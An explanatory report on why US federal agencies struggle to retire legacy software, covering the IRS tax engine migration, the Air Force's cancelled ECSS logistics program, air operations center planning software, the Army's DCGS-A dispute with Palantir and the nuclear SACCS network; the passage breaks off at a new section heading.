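The new engine had to produce the same output as the old one. TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024) describes how the IRS ran large volumes of data through both and compared the results. Testers sorted the differences into three groups. Some were errors in the Java code. Others came from faults or inconsistent data in the Master File, which might never have caused trouble in daily use but prevented the outputs from matching. The rest were differences that the IRS accepted after checking that they did not harm any system that received the data. The IRS therefore had to find the cause of each mismatch before deciding whether to fix it.

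The engine was also too slow. It was supposed to finish its work within three hours, but in October 2023 it was taking 4.6. It met the target consistently only after engineers increased the number of mainframe partitions it used from two to four.

The IRS then planned to run the old and new engines in parallel from April to December 2024. To qualify for the parallel run, the new engine had to complete 38 cycles without a defect. By September 2023 the project team knew it would miss that standard, because it could not fix the errors in code and data formats in time. In November the chief information officer verbally approved a new plan to test the most important cycles, fix as many defects as possible, start the parallel run on schedule and continue repairs during it.

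The briefing for that decision listed the risks. Serious defects might appear too late for the engine to run stably for a while before launch. The engine would not go through a peak filing season until after launch, and the team could not fully test the end-of-year cycles beforehand. Testing would compete with daily tax processing for mainframe capacity. The IRS would also have to keep the old programs ready as a fallback, which meant maintaining two versions of the same tax rules.

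In December 2023 the IRS marked the risk to the start of parallel running as closed in its reports to Congress. TIGTA objected that the defects remained and the workaround had only begun, and the IRS agreed to report the updated risk.

The IRS postponed the launch until after the 2025 filing season. It estimated that a six-month delay could cost up to $70 million. Danny Werfel, the commissioner at the time, said he did not want a failed launch to draw staff away from other modernization projects, according to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024).

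### Where the replacement stood in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 the IRS was aiming to replace the whole Master File by 2030. It later suspended two projects essential to the replacement and reassigned their staff, and by January 2023 the completion date was unknown, according to GAO's *Information Technology*. By September 2024 the IRS had a new target of fiscal 2028 and had spent $2 billion on the program since 2009. The three attempts had by then cost more than $5 billion in total, not adjusted for inflation, though the first covered much besides individual accounts.

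In March 2025 the IRS paused all 23 of its modernization programs, including this one, to reconsider its priorities, and by June it had drafted nine initiatives to pursue instead. It also lost many of the people who would do the work. In February 2025, 450 employees left its IT unit, and in March it placed 48 senior IT staff on leave and disbanded the office that oversaw the modernization plan, according to TIGTA's *Progress of Information Technology Modernization Efforts for Calendar Year 2024* (2025). By January 2026, 42 percent of its IT staff had left or moved to other duties, according to a later TIGTA review reported by FedScoop.

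The new engine went into service anyway, roughly on the revised schedule. The IRS reports that the Java versions of runs 12 and 15 have been running consistently in production since mid-2025. By the end of February 2026, in their first filing season, the agency had processed 50.9 million of the 51.5 million individual returns it had received. These early figures suggest that the switch did not disrupt processing, but they don't show whether every account was correct.

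Much of the Master File remains. Runs 12 and 15 account for only about 15 percent of its lines of code. In fiscal 2025 the IRS also put Java versions of runs 6 to 11 into service, and it plans to finish moving runs 2 to 11 and begin work on the runs that finalize accounts. The plan doesn't include a date for switching off the old system.

The IRS has had the same trouble retiring other systems. In 2015 it set up a program to consolidate more than 60 systems for managing taxpayers' cases. The program had spent $634 million by September 2024, but a year later the agency had not retired any of the old systems, according to TIGTA's *Although Enterprise Case Management Modernization Has Begun, No Legacy Systems Have Been* (2025). The IRS has since reported retiring one product, Entellitrak, after moving three programs off it.

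### State unemployment systems in 2020

In the spring of 2020, weekly unemployment claims in the United States rose from a few hundred thousand to several million. Congress also added a weekly supplement and extended benefits to self-employed people, so states had to change their software while handling the extra claims. Many states still processed claims with COBOL programs. New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, publicly asked for volunteers who knew the language.

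*COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, by the economist Michael Navarrete, compared daily credit and debit card spending in states that used COBOL for unemployment benefits with spending in states that had newer systems. It controlled for fixed differences between states and for daily nationwide changes. After the pandemic began, card spending fell further in the COBOL states, and more of their claimants waited a long time for payment. Navarrete also used the difference in spending to estimate the loss of national output, but that estimate relies on more assumptions than the comparison between states.

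The comparison is good evidence that outdated benefit systems did economic harm, but weaker evidence that COBOL itself caused it. States that kept COBOL may also have had older websites, fewer staff or poorer phone service, any of which could have delayed payments. Rewriting the COBOL without fixing those problems might have achieved little.

### The plan to move Social Security off COBOL

In March 2025 Wired reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, was planning to move the Social Security Administration's systems off COBOL within months. The agency pays retirement and disability benefits to tens of millions of people. According to its inspector general, it had more than 60 million lines of COBOL in 2016, about 60 times the size of the Individual Master File. Replacing that code would not take 60 times as much work, because COBOL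 is easier to read than assembly language.

The agency's own 2017 plan allowed about five years to modernize its core systems. It put much of that work aside during the pandemic in favor of services the public used directly. The 2025 plan called for a larger job in a fraction of the time, and the agency did not announce a completed migration that year.

The IRS's experience suggests the timetable was unrealistic even if software could have translated all of the code immediately. The IRS took more than a year just to move two runs, a small part of one system, from the start of parallel running to full service. Social Security would also have had to compare benefit calculations for people whose claims began under different versions of the law.

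### What AI translation has changed by 2026

The IRS's Auto-Translator Tool used pattern matching rather than a large language model. Reviewers mainly complained that the code it produced was slow, tangled and hard to maintain. A language model can probably write more natural Java than a pattern matcher, and it can help explain old code to programmers who never learned the language. Both abilities are useful as the people who know assembly language retire.

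There is little audited evidence on how well AI handles code like this. The IRS says it used AI-assisted tools to improve the performance of the Java code for the early runs. It does not claim that AI translated those runs, and it gives no error rate. TIGTA's audits of the core engine came out before the IRS reported this work, so they don't test it.

More natural code can also be harder to check. When a tool translates each instruction literally, a tester can match a piece of Java to the piece of assembly it came from. If a programmer or an AI reorganizes the logic to make it readable, testers lose that correspondence and have to rely on comparing the two systems' outputs. These tests may miss an error in a rule that applies to a few hundred taxpayers unless the data include one of them.

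The IRS's Java code was due to be finished in April 2023 and entered service in mid-2025. Testing, repairs and waiting took up the roughly two years between those dates. Some of that time went on correcting errors that better translation might have avoided. The rest had other causes, including faults in the old system that had to be investigated, limited mainframe capacity and the decision not to switch engines during a filing season.

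AI could also shorten some of these steps, for example by writing tests or tracing the cause of a mismatch, if people can trust its findings. A lack of realistic test data may limit how much it helps. In early 2020, nearly four years after the project began, developers were still testing with data they had made up, and their tests covered only about 45 percent of the code, against an industry standard of 80 percent. They reached 80 percent in May 2021, but the IRS refused their request to use live taxpayer records because the test software did not protect the records well enough. The agency now plans to create more realistic artificial tax records, which would let its teams test more thoroughly without copying taxpayers' information out of the production systems.

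## The Air Force's failed replacement of its logistics software

In 2005 the Air Force set out to replace hundreds of logistics programs at once with one commercial suite, the Expeditionary Combat Support System (ECSS). Its staff used the old programs to order supplies, track spare parts and manage repairs. The Air Force cancelled ECSS in November 2012 after spending $1 billion on what one top manager called "negligible" capability, according to Federal Times' *Report details factors behind flameout on $1B Air Force logistics project* (2013). It went back to maintaining the old programs.

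Two official studies explain most of what went wrong. Aronin, Bailey and colleagues (2011), at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that advises the Pentagon, examined the program in *Expeditionary Combat Support System* while it was still running. When the Air Force recommended cancellation, Senators John McCain and Carl Levin asked the Secretary of Defense why the program had failed and why it had taken so long to stop. Gary Bliss, head of the Pentagon office that analyzes troubled programs, answered in a memo the next summer. In *Root Cause Analysis of the Expeditionary Combat Support System Program* (2013), he blamed the Air Force's poor knowledge of its own working methods more than the software.

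### How one suite was supposed to replace hundreds of programs

ECSS was an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, software that runs an organization's purchasing, stock, maintenance and accounts from one central database. A mechanic checking whether a warehouse has a part sees the same record as a manager at headquarters. An ERP also makes people do each job the same way everywhere, and advocates expect much of the savings to come from that. Designing those common procedures is hard. Aronin and colleagues gave the example of identical new trucks at bases in Florida and Alaska. Road salt can corrode some parts much sooner in Alaska, but one procedure has to suit both bases.

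The commercial product is closer to a toolkit than a finished system, so the buyer usually hires a specialist firm, called a systems integrator, to build the system. The integrator first draws a blueprint of every job the ERP will handle. ECSS was going to manage the maintenance of C-17 cargo aircraft but not their flight schedules, so its blueprint had to cover how the Air Force ordered, stored, installed and disposed of C-17 tires. The integrator then compares each job with the way the commercial software does it. Where they differ, either the staff change their practice or the integrator writes extra code. People who know the old systems also have to correct the data in them, convert it to the new format and check the result. The buyer normally tries the new system at a few sites before extending it to the rest.

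The Air Force chose Oracle's software in October 2005 and hired Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) as its integrator in September 2006. SAP protested the first award and IBM the second. GAO rejected both protests, but they delayed the program by 11 months. The Air Force originally planned to approve the whole system for full use by 2010.

### How many systems ECSS was replacing

Auditors found in 1998 that the Defense Department had no complete list of its systems. The figures given for ECSS suggest that Air Force logistics still had no reliable list a decade later.

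| Number of systems | What the number described | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 420 | Aging systems ECSS would replace, in the program's early descriptions | Bliss |
| 240 | Legacy systems ECSS would replace, as of December 2009 | GAO, in Aronin and colleagues |
| More than 200 | Systems in use for Air Force logistics in 2011, all of which ECSS would replace | Aronin and colleagues |
| More than 100 | Logistics systems under the general who ran ECSS, all of which he hoped to replace | Aronin and colleagues |
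| 12 | Systems the first release would absorb, in a January 2011 briefing | Aronin and colleagues |

Some of the spread comes from different definitions and changes in the plan, so it doesn't prove that the Air Force had lost track of 180 systems. But the first two numbers both described what ECSS would replace, and the second is little more than half the first. An official estimating the savings from switching off old systems could have been wrong by nearly a factor of two because of the count alone.

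The interfaces were harder to count and probably mattered more. GAO listed 830 for all of ECSS. After the cancellation, the Air Force's own review team conservatively estimated that ECSS had 28 times as many interfaces as any ERP ever attempted. That is hard to reconcile with GAO's figures, since the Army's logistics ERP had 106, about an eighth as many as ECSS. The team may have been counting something different, but by either measure ECSS had far more interfaces than its nearest equivalents.

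For the first release alone, the January 2011 briefing listed 142 interfaces with 58 other systems. Each interface needed a functional specification, a technical specification and a record of what the two sides had agreed, for a total of 426 documents in addition to the code. The program had delivered only part of this material by December 2010.

Many of the connected systems belonged to other parts of the Defense Department, and the Air Force could not retire or change them. For example, Oracle's product could process invoices, but the Air Force had to use Wide Area Workflow, an invoicing system run by the department's contract management agency. ECSS therefore needed custom code to connect to that system, and the result did less than Oracle's product could do on its own. If the agency changed its side of the interface, the ECSS program would have to pay to adapt.

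### Why the Air Force could not say what the new system should do

Bliss argued that an organization buying an ERP is mainly buying a new way of working, so it has to map how it works now and how it wants to work later. The first map separates useful steps from wasteful ones, so that the new system doesn't copy the waste. He said the most fundamental reason ECSS failed was that the Air Force drew neither map well enough, at a scale it could act on.

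He also explained why logistics software is harder to replace than a weapon. A military service can make its units use a new weapon by delivering it and retiring the old one. But supply and repair cannot stop while the software is being replaced, because aircraft still need parts, so the old procedures had to keep working until the new ones were ready.

The Air Force left much of the mapping to its contractor, CSC. CSC led the work of defining what the system had to do, and it also stood to be paid for building whatever that required. A Pentagon cost official called this one of the "perverse incentives for contractor performance." CSC was also short of people who knew Oracle's software. It added 66 such people between September 2009 and May 2010, but program documents from that May still listed the shortage as a risk.

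Aronin and colleagues agreed that the people who started ECSS did not understand what they were buying, but thought it possible that nobody could have known how long it would take or what it would cost. An organization may only be able to estimate a large ERP project once the blueprint is done, and the blueprint is a large part of the expense. If so, the first estimate in 2005 would have been a guess however competent the planners were. That wouldn't excuse committing to the whole program based on a guess, since the Air Force could have paid for the blueprint first.

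### How a commercial product became a custom one

The Air Force planned to buy Oracle's suite and change it as little as possible, so its staff would have to change how they worked. For example, a mechanic might not be able to order a fan belt until he had recorded an oil check, because the standard checklist put that step first. Staff from different bases often did the same job differently, and in meetings with the integrator any of them could say that none of the product's methods suited their work. Agreement came slowly, and it was easier to settle disputes by writing more code.

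Senior leaders had argued for the standard product from the start, in speeches, briefings and articles, and Bliss was perplexed that the strategy collapsed anyway. His explanation was that without maps of the old and new methods, program staff had no firm basis for refusing a logistics expert's request. A leader could say that the Air Force should adapt to the software, but someone still had to show that a particular base could do without a particular step.

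In 2005, Oracle's own software also could not run a heavy maintenance depot or do long-term planning, so Oracle's bid combined it with products from two other companies. The Air Force believed that the three products already worked together or easily could. It learned otherwise almost immediately after awarding the contract and discussed ending it and holding a new competition, but carried on. In May 2009 it dropped the other two products because Oracle had by then added the missing functions. The program manager estimated that the attempt to combine the products had used $159 million and about a year.

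Oracle agreed to make some changes to its standard software at no extra charge, so the Air Force did not have to maintain them as custom code. The first release still needed about 250 custom items, including the 142 interfaces and 43 programs for converting old data. Earlier estimates had been much higher, but Aronin and colleagues could not tell how much of the reduction was real, because the program had moved a lot of work from the first release to a later one.

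### A contract and a schedule that hid the problems

The Pentagon treated the integrator's work as a standard commercial service and required a fixed-price contract. Such a contract suits a buyer who knows exactly what to order, but ECSS kept changing, and each change meant negotiating another price. Bliss concluded that the government ended up paying all of CSC's costs without getting the detailed cost reports it would have received under a cost-reimbursement contract.

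Program offices often watch a contractor's spending by comparing what the finished work should have cost with what it did cost:

cost variance = budgeted cost of work done − actual cost of work done

A negative variance means that the work is over budget. The ECSS program recorded the two amounts as equal in every period, so the variance was always zero. The office later decided that the method was ineffective for a fixed-price contract and removed the requirement.

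The schedule was no better and, according to program documents, had no critical path before July 2010. The critical path is the chain of tasks that determines the earliest possible finish. Managers find it from a master schedule, which lists every task, the people assigned to it and the tasks that must finish first. GAO's *Case Studies 1, 5, 6, and 16* notes that the schedules GAO had examined did not meet best practices and that the Defense Department later cited the lack of a proper master schedule as a major cause of the failure. Bliss counted poor measurement among the program's crucial shortcomings. He called it speculative whether better figures would have saved the program, but they would at least have shown the trouble sooner.

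Aronin and colleagues tried to make up for the missing reports with CSC's monthly briefings. They listed the 138 tasks that CSC had said it would finish on particular dates between April and December 2010, then looked for each in later briefings. CSC had completed 62 on time and 14 at least a month late. The other 62 never appeared as finished, and nobody reading the briefings could tell whether CSC had completed, dropped or forgotten them. Because the tasks varied in importance, these counts are a poor measure of how much of the system was ready, but they do show that the Air Force could learn little from the briefings, its main source of information.

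The Air Force's review team also blamed frequent leadership changes, muddled governance and poor preparation of staff for new ways of working. It reported six root causes and four contributing factors, according to the Dayton Daily News' *Air Force report finds faults in $1B program cancellation*, and FEDweek listed the use of the wrong acquisition tool among them. The Air Force said it found no misconduct by its personnel that warranted further investigation. Bliss does not list leadership turnover among his root causes, and may have regarded it as one more reason that nobody corrected the deeper problem.

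The Air Force tried to give the program a leader with more authority. In July 2009 it promoted Kenneth Moran to brigadier general and put him in charge of both ECSS and the more than 100 logistics systems he wanted ECSS to replace. By then CSC had spent about two years on requirements and blueprints, with little government oversight.

### The repeated restarts

In September 2009 the Pentagon told the Air Force to work only on the first part of ECSS and split the program from three parts into four. In August 2010, five years after its first spending, the program missed a legal deadline for a decision to deploy it fully. That triggered another review, which divided the first part into four pilots. In September 2011 leaders found the program four to six months behind and ordered the office to work out what to do next. The following February, Marine Corps Base Quantico's *ECSS Program Anticipates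 Reset* (2012) reported that an announcement of another restructuring was imminent. The expected finish had moved from 2010 to 2016 and then to 2017.

The estimated cost also rose, from $3.0 billion to $5.2 billion. GAO put the increase at 75 percent, while the program manager put it at 34 percent because the first estimate had left out about $0.9 billion for risk that the second included. It is also unclear how much of ECSS the higher figure covered. The program manager told Aronin and colleagues that it covered all four parts, while Bliss described what appears to be the same estimate as covering only the first. If Bliss was right, there was no estimate for the other three parts.

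Extracting data from the old systems was the largest source of cost growth that the program manager identified, apart from risk. It added $544 million, partly because the work was harder than expected and partly because the program had taken over a bill first assigned to the Air Force's major commands. The Air Force cancelled ECSS before spending that money. The program never spent more in a year than it had budgeted, so all the growth was in the projected cost of future work.

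The Air Force had projected $12.3 billion in benefits from all four parts of ECSS, of which $677 million, about 5 percent, would come from the first. After the Pentagon had twice ordered the program office to confine itself to the first part, the office still cited the benefits of the whole program in its briefings. Bliss called this "especially pernicious" because officials were weighing the cost of one part against the benefits of all four.

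The first pilot, at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts, covered vehicle maintenance and tool management. In March 2011, nearly six years after the program began, a Pentagon planning document concluded that the pilot was not fit to extend to the rest of the Air Force because it lacked adequate reporting and financial processing and needed a better way to manage tools.

Bliss found that over-optimism, a preference for the status quo and the money already spent all seemed to have kept the program going. The Defense Department also had legal deadlines for making its accounts auditable, and in late 2010 the hope that ECSS would help meet them was one reason for continuing. By 2012 officials could see that ECSS would miss those deadlines and that the Air Force would have to keep paying for the old systems in the meantime, which became a major reason to stop.

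He defended part of the delay, arguing that officials needed solid evidence before ending a program of that size. That defense is reasonable for 2010, when they had only just begun to collect useful measurements. It is weaker after September 2011. By then the new figures showed that the program still could not meet its targets, but the Air Force took another 14 months to recommend cancellation.

The Air Force's review team said that ECSS "wasn't the failure people think it was" and that much of the work could be reused, though the team could not estimate how much. Blueprints and cleaned data might well have had some value later. But in 2012 the department decided to modify, modernize and sustain the existing systems, so the systems ECSS was meant to retire stayed in place and needed years more work.

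### Why the Army and Navy got further

ERP projects have a poor record in business too. A widely quoted figure is that 75 percent fail. Aronin and colleagues traced it to a survey answered by 34 companies. Software vendors had chosen the companies and had reason to pick their successes. The sample is too small to establish the failure rate, but ECSS would have been a risky purchase even for a well-prepared buyer.

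The Army and Navy bought similar systems in the same period. The Global Combat Support System–Army (GCSS-Army) did replace older logistics programs, and Bliss considered the Navy's ERP a success, though not one without flaws. GAO's figures from the end of 2009 show how the three plans compared:

| | ECSS | GCSS-Army | Navy ERP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older systems to replace | 240 | 7 | 98 |
| Interfaces | 830 | 106 | 51 |
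| Users | 250,000 | 169,880 | 66,000 |
| Locations | 186 | 379 | 53 |
| Estimated lifetime cost | $5.2 billion | $3.9 billion | $2.4 billion |

The clearest difference between the Army's plan and the Air Force's is that the Army had only seven old systems to replace, while the Air Force had 240. The Army intended to install its new system at twice as many locations, for two-thirds as many users. With so few old systems, a team can trace their rules and data far more easily and switch them off in a few steps, without running a mixture of old and new programs for years. The Army's plan was still expensive, at three-quarters of the estimate for ECSS.

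The Navy had 98 systems to replace, which suggests that the number of old systems was not decisive. It had the fewest interfaces of the three. It had also run three pilot projects before starting, which Bliss thought gave it a way of working that it could accept. The Air Force first promised to transform all of its logistics, then divided the work into pilots after five years. Three programs are too few to separate the effects of size and preparation, but in this group, having fewer interfaces and practicing early both favored the services that finished.

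The Pentagon also failed to give all the military services one pay and personnel system. It cancelled the Defense Integrated Military Human Resources System (DIMHRS) in 2010, two years before it cancelled ECSS, and the services kept separate systems. Like ECSS, DIMHRS required organizations with different rules and habits to accept one way of doing a job. That is harder with pay, because a service that gives up one of its rules may change what its members earn.

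### The old business systems since 2012

While ECSS was foundering, the White House was trying to catch failing projects earlier. OMB began publishing ratings of major IT investments in 2009, and in 2010 it started face-to-face reviews to turn around or end the worst ones. Congress gave agencies' chief information officers more power in 2014. According to GAO's *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025), these efforts had been inconsistent. Agencies and OMB were not fully carrying out the legally required yearly reviews of IT holdings, and OMB's leadership on the issue had slipped since 2023. Of the 1,881 recommendations on IT management that GAO had made since 2010, 463 were still open.

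Those reviews matter for retiring software because they are one of the few times an agency has to look at all its systems together and decide which to keep. The Defense Department defines a legacy system narrowly, which makes that decision easy to postpone. In 2025 the department still had no current plan for its 60-year-old contract management system.

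## Replacing command and intelligence software

When ECSS failed, the Air Force could keep using its old logistics programs. Over the same years it was trying to replace the software it uses to plan air campaigns, and the old version outlasted that attempt too.

### How an air operations center plans a day of flying

An air operations center is the headquarters from which one commander directs military flights in a region. Its staff choose targets, assign aircraft, schedule refueling and keep friendly aircraft out of each other's way. The Air Force has 21 of these centers and treats their equipment as a weapon system called the Falconer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for ‘Next-Gen’ Air Operations Center*, published in February 2026.

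The center's main product is the air tasking order. It usually covers 24 hours and assigns each unit its missions, times and weapons. A separate airspace control order sets the routes, altitudes and zones that aircraft may use. A tasking order takes about three days to prepare, so the staff are always working on several while crews fly the current one.

Suppose that planners want to destroy a bridge. Target specialists put it on a ranked list, and weapons specialists calculate that it will take four bombs, which two fighters can carry. The planners find two fighters at a distant base. Each will burn 36,000 pounds of fuel on the trip, must land with 4,000 in reserve, and takes off with 20,000:

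fuel needed from a tanker = 36,000 + 4,000 − 20,000 = 20,000 pounds per fighter

The pair needs 40,000 pounds of fuel, so a tanker that can offload 120,000 pounds can support three pairs. If that tanker breaks down, the planners must find another or give up as many as three targets, and either choice may also change the airspace order. A real order contains hundreds of these dependencies or more.

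Since 2000 the main program for this work has been the Theater Battle Management Core System (TBMCS). In 2005 it provided 90 percent of a center's functions, according to the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E. Another program helps planners match aircraft to targets. The centers also use a version of the Global Command and Control System. In 1997 that system shut down when testers moved its clock forward. By 2017 the centers' software, then at version 10.1, combined 43 applications, which several Air Force, Army and joint offices maintained separately.

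### The 10.2 upgrade and its cancellation

Security weaknesses and problems between its applications would eventually make version 10.1 unsustainable, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *A Critical Change to the Air Operations Center–Weapon System Increment 10.2 Program* (2017). In 2007 the Air Force chose a replacement, 10.2, which would combine 48 applications into a single system that was easier to update and secure. Full development began in 2013, with Northrop Grumman as the contractor.

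The program office did not control many of the 48 applications and could not change them directly, so it had trouble getting them to exchange data. Northrop Grumman assembled the software by hand, which was slow and led to errors, and gave security requirements too little priority. The company began with nine people and only slowly built up to 40. These criticisms come from the Air Force's report to Congress, so they may be harder on the contractor than on the service, although the Air Force also admitted that its officials had underestimated the complexity.

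The government sent the contractor formal warnings in September 2014 and September 2015, and both times Northrop Grumman failed to fix the problems. In March 2016 the program declared a "critical change," the legal term for a delay of at least a year or a cost increase of at least 25 percent. The Air Force moved the decision on full deployment from January 2017 to December 2019 and raised its cost estimates:

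| 10.2 cost estimate ($ millions) | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Research, development and testing | 375 | 745 |
| Procurement | 439 | 434 |
| Operations and support | 1,896 | 2,396 |
| Total | 2,710 | 3,575 |

More than half of the $865 million increase was in the cost of operating and supporting the system, although press coverage focused on the doubling of development costs. The Air Force would also have to pay to keep 10.1 running longer, a cost withheld from the public version of the audit.

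In November 2016 the Air Force told Congress that 10.2 had no suitable alternative, and that upgrading 10.1 instead would cost more and take longer. The following April, the Senate Armed Services Committee refused to approve the money and the Air Force stopped work. The Inspector General published the audit in May. The Inspector General made no recommendations, because the Air Force had already restructured the program, but promised to keep monitoring progress.

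The Air Force cancelled the Air Operations Center 10.2 contract in July 2017 (Defense News, *Air Force cancels Air Operations Center 10.2 contract, starts new Pathfinder effort*, 2017) and ended the program the following January. Senator John McCain said the service had spent more than half a billion dollars over ten years without getting any meaningful capability (Daily Caller News Foundation, *Air Force Cancels Air Weapons System After Sinking More Than $500 Million*).

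### Kessel Run's replacement for the planning software

The Air Force then tried building the software itself. It started a small project with the Pentagon's innovation unit, which works with commercial technology firms. The project grew into Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that releases software in small pieces and revises it after users try it. Kessel Run's first tools each handled one problem at the center that runs Middle East air operations from Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. One tool scheduled refueling, which the staff had been planning on a whiteboard.

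In November 2020 the center asked for a full replacement. Its staff complained about continuing problems with TBMCS and wanted to test the new software "even if we expect some initial pain," according to Katz and Ising (2021), writing for Kessel Run. A month later Kessel Run set up KRADOS there, a suite of nine applications that draw on the same data. By May 2021 planners could use it to build a tasking order, a job that had usually taken dozens of people working on separate systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFCENT Can Now Generate Air Tasking Orders in the Cloud*. Kessel Run said that TBMCS would start being removed from the centers over the next year.

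On November 20, 2022, the Al Udeid center replaced TBMCS with KRADOS. It was the first time the center had built and flown its tasking and airspace orders without TBMCS, according to AFCENT, the Air Force command for the region. That was 15 years after the Air Force chose 10.2 to replace the old version.

The old software stayed in use elsewhere. DefenseScoop (2023) reported in August 2023 that air wings, which carry out the orders, were still using TBMCS to plan and execute their flying. In *Air Operations Center*, part of its annual report for fiscal 2024, DOT&E described 10.1 as the backbone of the centers and expected them to move to a mixture of old and new software. In February 2026, 10.1 was still the version in service, although KRADOS had begun to reach other centers, so TBMCS was almost certainly still running at most centers.

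That month Kessel Run announced another program, the Next-Generation Air Operations Center, and said it wanted to award a contract in June 2027. One of the hurdles it expected was connecting old systems to modern ones, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force launches program to modernize Air Operations Centers*.

Kessel Run got further than the 10.2 program, probably in part because it started small. It could fix one planning problem at one center, Al Udeid, whose staff wanted the new software, while TBMCS did everything else. The drawback is that the Air Force has had to maintain both sets of software for years, and each new center may have local connections and habits that Al Udeid did not have.

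### The Army's DCGS-A and the dispute with Palantir

The Air Force had trouble building a working replacement, while the Army's dispute was over whether to build one at all when many users already preferred a commercial product.

The Distributed Common Ground System–Army (DCGS-A) gathers intelligence from drones, radio intercepts, informants and other sources so that analysts can search and combine it. Analysts in Afghanistan complained that it was slow, hard to use and prone to crashing. They wanted to connect a phone number in one report to a person named in another without hours of work. In 2010 Michael Flynn, then the senior U.S. military intelligence officer in Afghanistan, made an urgent request for better tools. Some units obtained software from Palantir, a data-analysis company, and many of their analysts liked it. In 2012 the Army's testers judged DCGS-A neither effective nor suitable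 for operations.

Army officials replied that DCGS-A did much more than Palantir's product and connected to many more sources. They also worried about depending on one company's proprietary software. These concerns were reasonable, since a good analysis tool still needs links to all the sensors that feed it. But some analysts still could not use the system they had.

The dispute went to court over the next version, Increment 2. The Army wanted a single contractor to design, develop and integrate it, according to the Federal Circuit's *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018). Palantir argued that the Army's request for bids made it impossible to offer an existing product, contrary to a 1994 law that requires agencies to buy commercial products as far as practicable. GAO, which hears protests over federal contracts, rejected the complaint. Palantir then won at the Court of Federal Claims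 in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. USA* (2016), where both sides agreed that government agencies had already bought its platform as a commercial product.

A three-judge Federal Circuit panel unanimously upheld the ruling in September 2018, according to Crowell & Moring's *Litigation Forecast 2019*. The Army had broken the law by not properly determining whether a commercial product could meet its needs before it asked for bids. The courts barred it from going ahead with the procurement until it had done so (Inside Government Contracts, *Federal Circuit Charts New Terrain in Commercial Item Contracting*, 2018). The courts did not rule that Palantir's software was better or order the Army to buy it.

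By then the Army had changed its approach. It split the work into smaller purchases, and in March 2018 it hired Palantir and Raytheon to adapt existing products for units in the field. A year later it chose Palantir, which later supplied the Maven Smart System, the platform through which the military came to use AI models such as Claude. Palantir also won the contract for a later part of the replacement, a system that stores and organizes intelligence data for higher headquarters. Splitting up the work let the Army replace the analysis tools while the rest of DCGS-A kept running. It also left the Army relying on Palantir for part of its intelligence work, as officials had feared.

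The Air Force had chosen a commercial product for ECSS before it understood its own needs, whereas the Army assumed from the start that it needed a custom system. Both services committed to a solution before properly checking the alternatives.

### The nuclear network that ran on floppy disks

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS) helps coordinate U.S. nuclear forces, including missiles, bombers and the tankers that support them. In 2016 GAO reported that it ran on an IBM Series/1, a 1970s computer, and stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. The Defense Department planned to update the storage, terminals and some other equipment by the end of fiscal 2017.

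The Air Force finished replacing the disks with solid-state storage in June 2019, nearly two years after that date. The rest of the network stayed in place. The commander of the squadron that ran SACCS considered its age an advantage because attackers could not reach it over the internet. A modern replacement for the whole network could lose that protection unless its designers also kept it isolated.

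The Air Force has said little publicly about SACCS since then, so it is unclear how much of the older equipment remains. GAO later reviewed Air Force nuclear communications but examined only the six most expensive systems, which did not include SACCS. The Air Force's nuclear command network had 62 component systems, and GAO found that the service understood their short-term needs better than their long-term ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

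### Why command software is harder to replace than office software

**An air operations center cannot pause its work for an upgrade**, because crews need a new order every day. The IRS, by contrast, could delay its new tax engine until after the filing season. This constraint can push commanders to accept software with known faults. In 2017 the Air Force had two upgrades to 10.1 ready, and its own testers had found security weaknesses in both. One also had a critical fault in the connection between TBMCS and the centers that coordinate air support for ground troops. According to DOT&E, the Air Force installed both, judging that better access controls and other improvements outweighed the risk. That may have been the right decision, since the version being replaced also had weaknesses.

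A new program can also lack a function the old one had. One of the 2017 upgrades included new software for managing imagery that could not do everything the existing image library did. DOT&E recommended keeping the library until the new software could. In a command center, a missing function could delay a strike or leave a crew with an outdated picture of the target.

**Operators rely on the software they trained on.** In an emergency, they have little time to find a button in a new program. Training therefore has to change with the software, and while only some centers use KRADOS, planners who move between centers may have to know both systems. Still, some operators want new software. The staff at Al Udeid asked for KRADOS before it was finished, and some analysts in Afghanistan preferred Palantir to the Army's official system. Both groups were willing to switch because they had used the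 old software enough to know its faults.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) notes that surveys are often the only way to assess how much workload, fatigue and frustration a system causes its operators.

**Allies and other U.S. services connect to TBMCS.** The centers sometimes use a separate network shared with coalition partners, as well as secret and top-secret U.S. networks. The Air Force cannot order an ally to update its software on the same day, so a new program has to produce orders that partners' older programs can read, or the Air Force has to keep the old program running for them. The same is true within the U.S. military, where some air wings were still using TBMCS in 2023.

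**Changes need testing under realistic conditions.** An operational test checks whether ordinary military users can do their mission with a system, including under cyberattack. DOT&E's fiscal 2020 *Air Operations Center* reported that the Air Force would fully test its new software, Block 20, once enough of it was ready to replace 10.1. Waiting made sense, because testing a few unfinished applications would not show whether a center could run a war with them. But Al Udeid began relying on KRADOS in real operations in November 2022, and by the end of fiscal 2024 the Air Force still had not run an operational test of Block 20 or produced a test strategy that DOT&E would approve.

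DOT&E had too little data to judge whether the new software was effective or could withstand a cyberattack. In fiscal 2024, testers attacked the system at a center that had both versions installed, but operational constraints and decisions by its administrators kept them from testing the new one. Daily use at Al Udeid is evidence that KRADOS can produce orders, but weaker evidence of how it would perform in a large war, when a center might have to plan many more flights while an enemy attacked its networks.

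The Space Force has had a similar problem with the software that tracks objects in orbit. It accepted a new system called ATLAS in September 2025, but the version tested earlier that year lacked the minimum functions needed to switch off the decades-old system it was meant to replace, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Key Space Force C2 Upgrade Still Faces Issues*. In March 2026 officials were still working on the changes that would let them retire the old system.

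## Removing Kaspersky and Huawei products

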